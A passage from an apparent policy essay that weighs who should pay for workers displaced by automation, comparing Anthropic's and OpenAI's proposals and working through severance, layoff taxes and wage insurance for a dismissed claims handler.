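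Taxing profits is a good way to raise money if the aim is to help people rather than to slow automation. Parr (2022), in *Automation, Unemployment, and Taxation*, argues that societies can embrace automation if they compensate the workers it displaces by creating new opportunities for employment. A post based on that paper for the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, argues for higher corporation tax on all firms instead of a special tax on those that automate. This avoids counting automated tasks, but a firm that kept all its staff pays the same rate as one that dismissed half of them.

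Anthropic and OpenAI both have an interest in which of these ideas governments adopt. Taxpayers would fund Anthropic's wage insurance and tax credits. Anthropic mentions levies on AI use only among the candidate policies for its most extreme scenario, and says it isn't ready to advocate any of those policies. OpenAI gives no tax rates. Neither company suggests that customers should pay more today for each person they replace with its software, a charge that would reduce demand for the software.

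Some of the proposals run against the companies' own interests. A special tax on AI profits would fall on both companies, and rules on the pace of displacement would reduce Anthropic's sales. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* promises $350 million for policy research and fellowships and says the company is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. It also accepts that voluntary action can't replace rules that hold every company to the same standard. A small levy on AI use would be a fair test of Anthropic's willingness to contribute. At 5% of the program's price, the levy would raise 720 a year for the claims handler's job, five times what a Swedish employer pays into a job security council on her salary.

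### Which costs belong to whom

A workable rule is to charge the firm for costs that its decision creates and that it could reduce by deciding differently. The industry should pool costs that would be too large or too uncertain for one firm to bear, and the state should cover costs that don't depend on who caused the loss.

| Cost | Who should pay | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, the search for another job, deferred wages | The firm | It has the information and made any promises |
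| Severance | The firm | It chooses to dismiss and receives the saving first |
| Unemployment benefits after a dismissal | The firm, through a layoff tax that is lower for small employers | Otherwise it ignores this cost when it decides |
| Advisers, short courses, severance when an employer fails | The industry, through a levy | Every firm may need them, and the one that fails can't pay |
| Wage insurance, long-term unemployment, beginners nobody hires | The state | No single firm caused the loss, or nobody can prove which did |

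The claims handler's firm would pay her 36,000 in severance, at three months' pay plus half a month per year of service, and a layoff tax of 9,600 to cover her benefits. The state could add up to 10,000 in wage insurance. Together, these payments would cover up to 55,600 of the 62,000 she can expect to lose, and the firm would recover its 45,600 in a little over 16 months. A firm that couldn't wait that long would need to show its accounts to qualify for a lower charge.

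A firm should be responsible for an agency worker who has done the same work there for years. Otherwise, the charge will encourage employers to use more agency staff. A shopkeeper with one bookkeeper should pay less than an insurer, because a single layoff could use up most of his year's income. The pooled fund would pay the rest of the bookkeeper's severance.

If every insurer faces the same charges, they will pass some of the cost on to policyholders, and premiums will fall a little more slowly. Policyholders would then be helping to pay for a change that benefits them. Charges of 45,600 for each of six dismissed claims handlers come to 273,600, or about five cents for each of five million policyholders.
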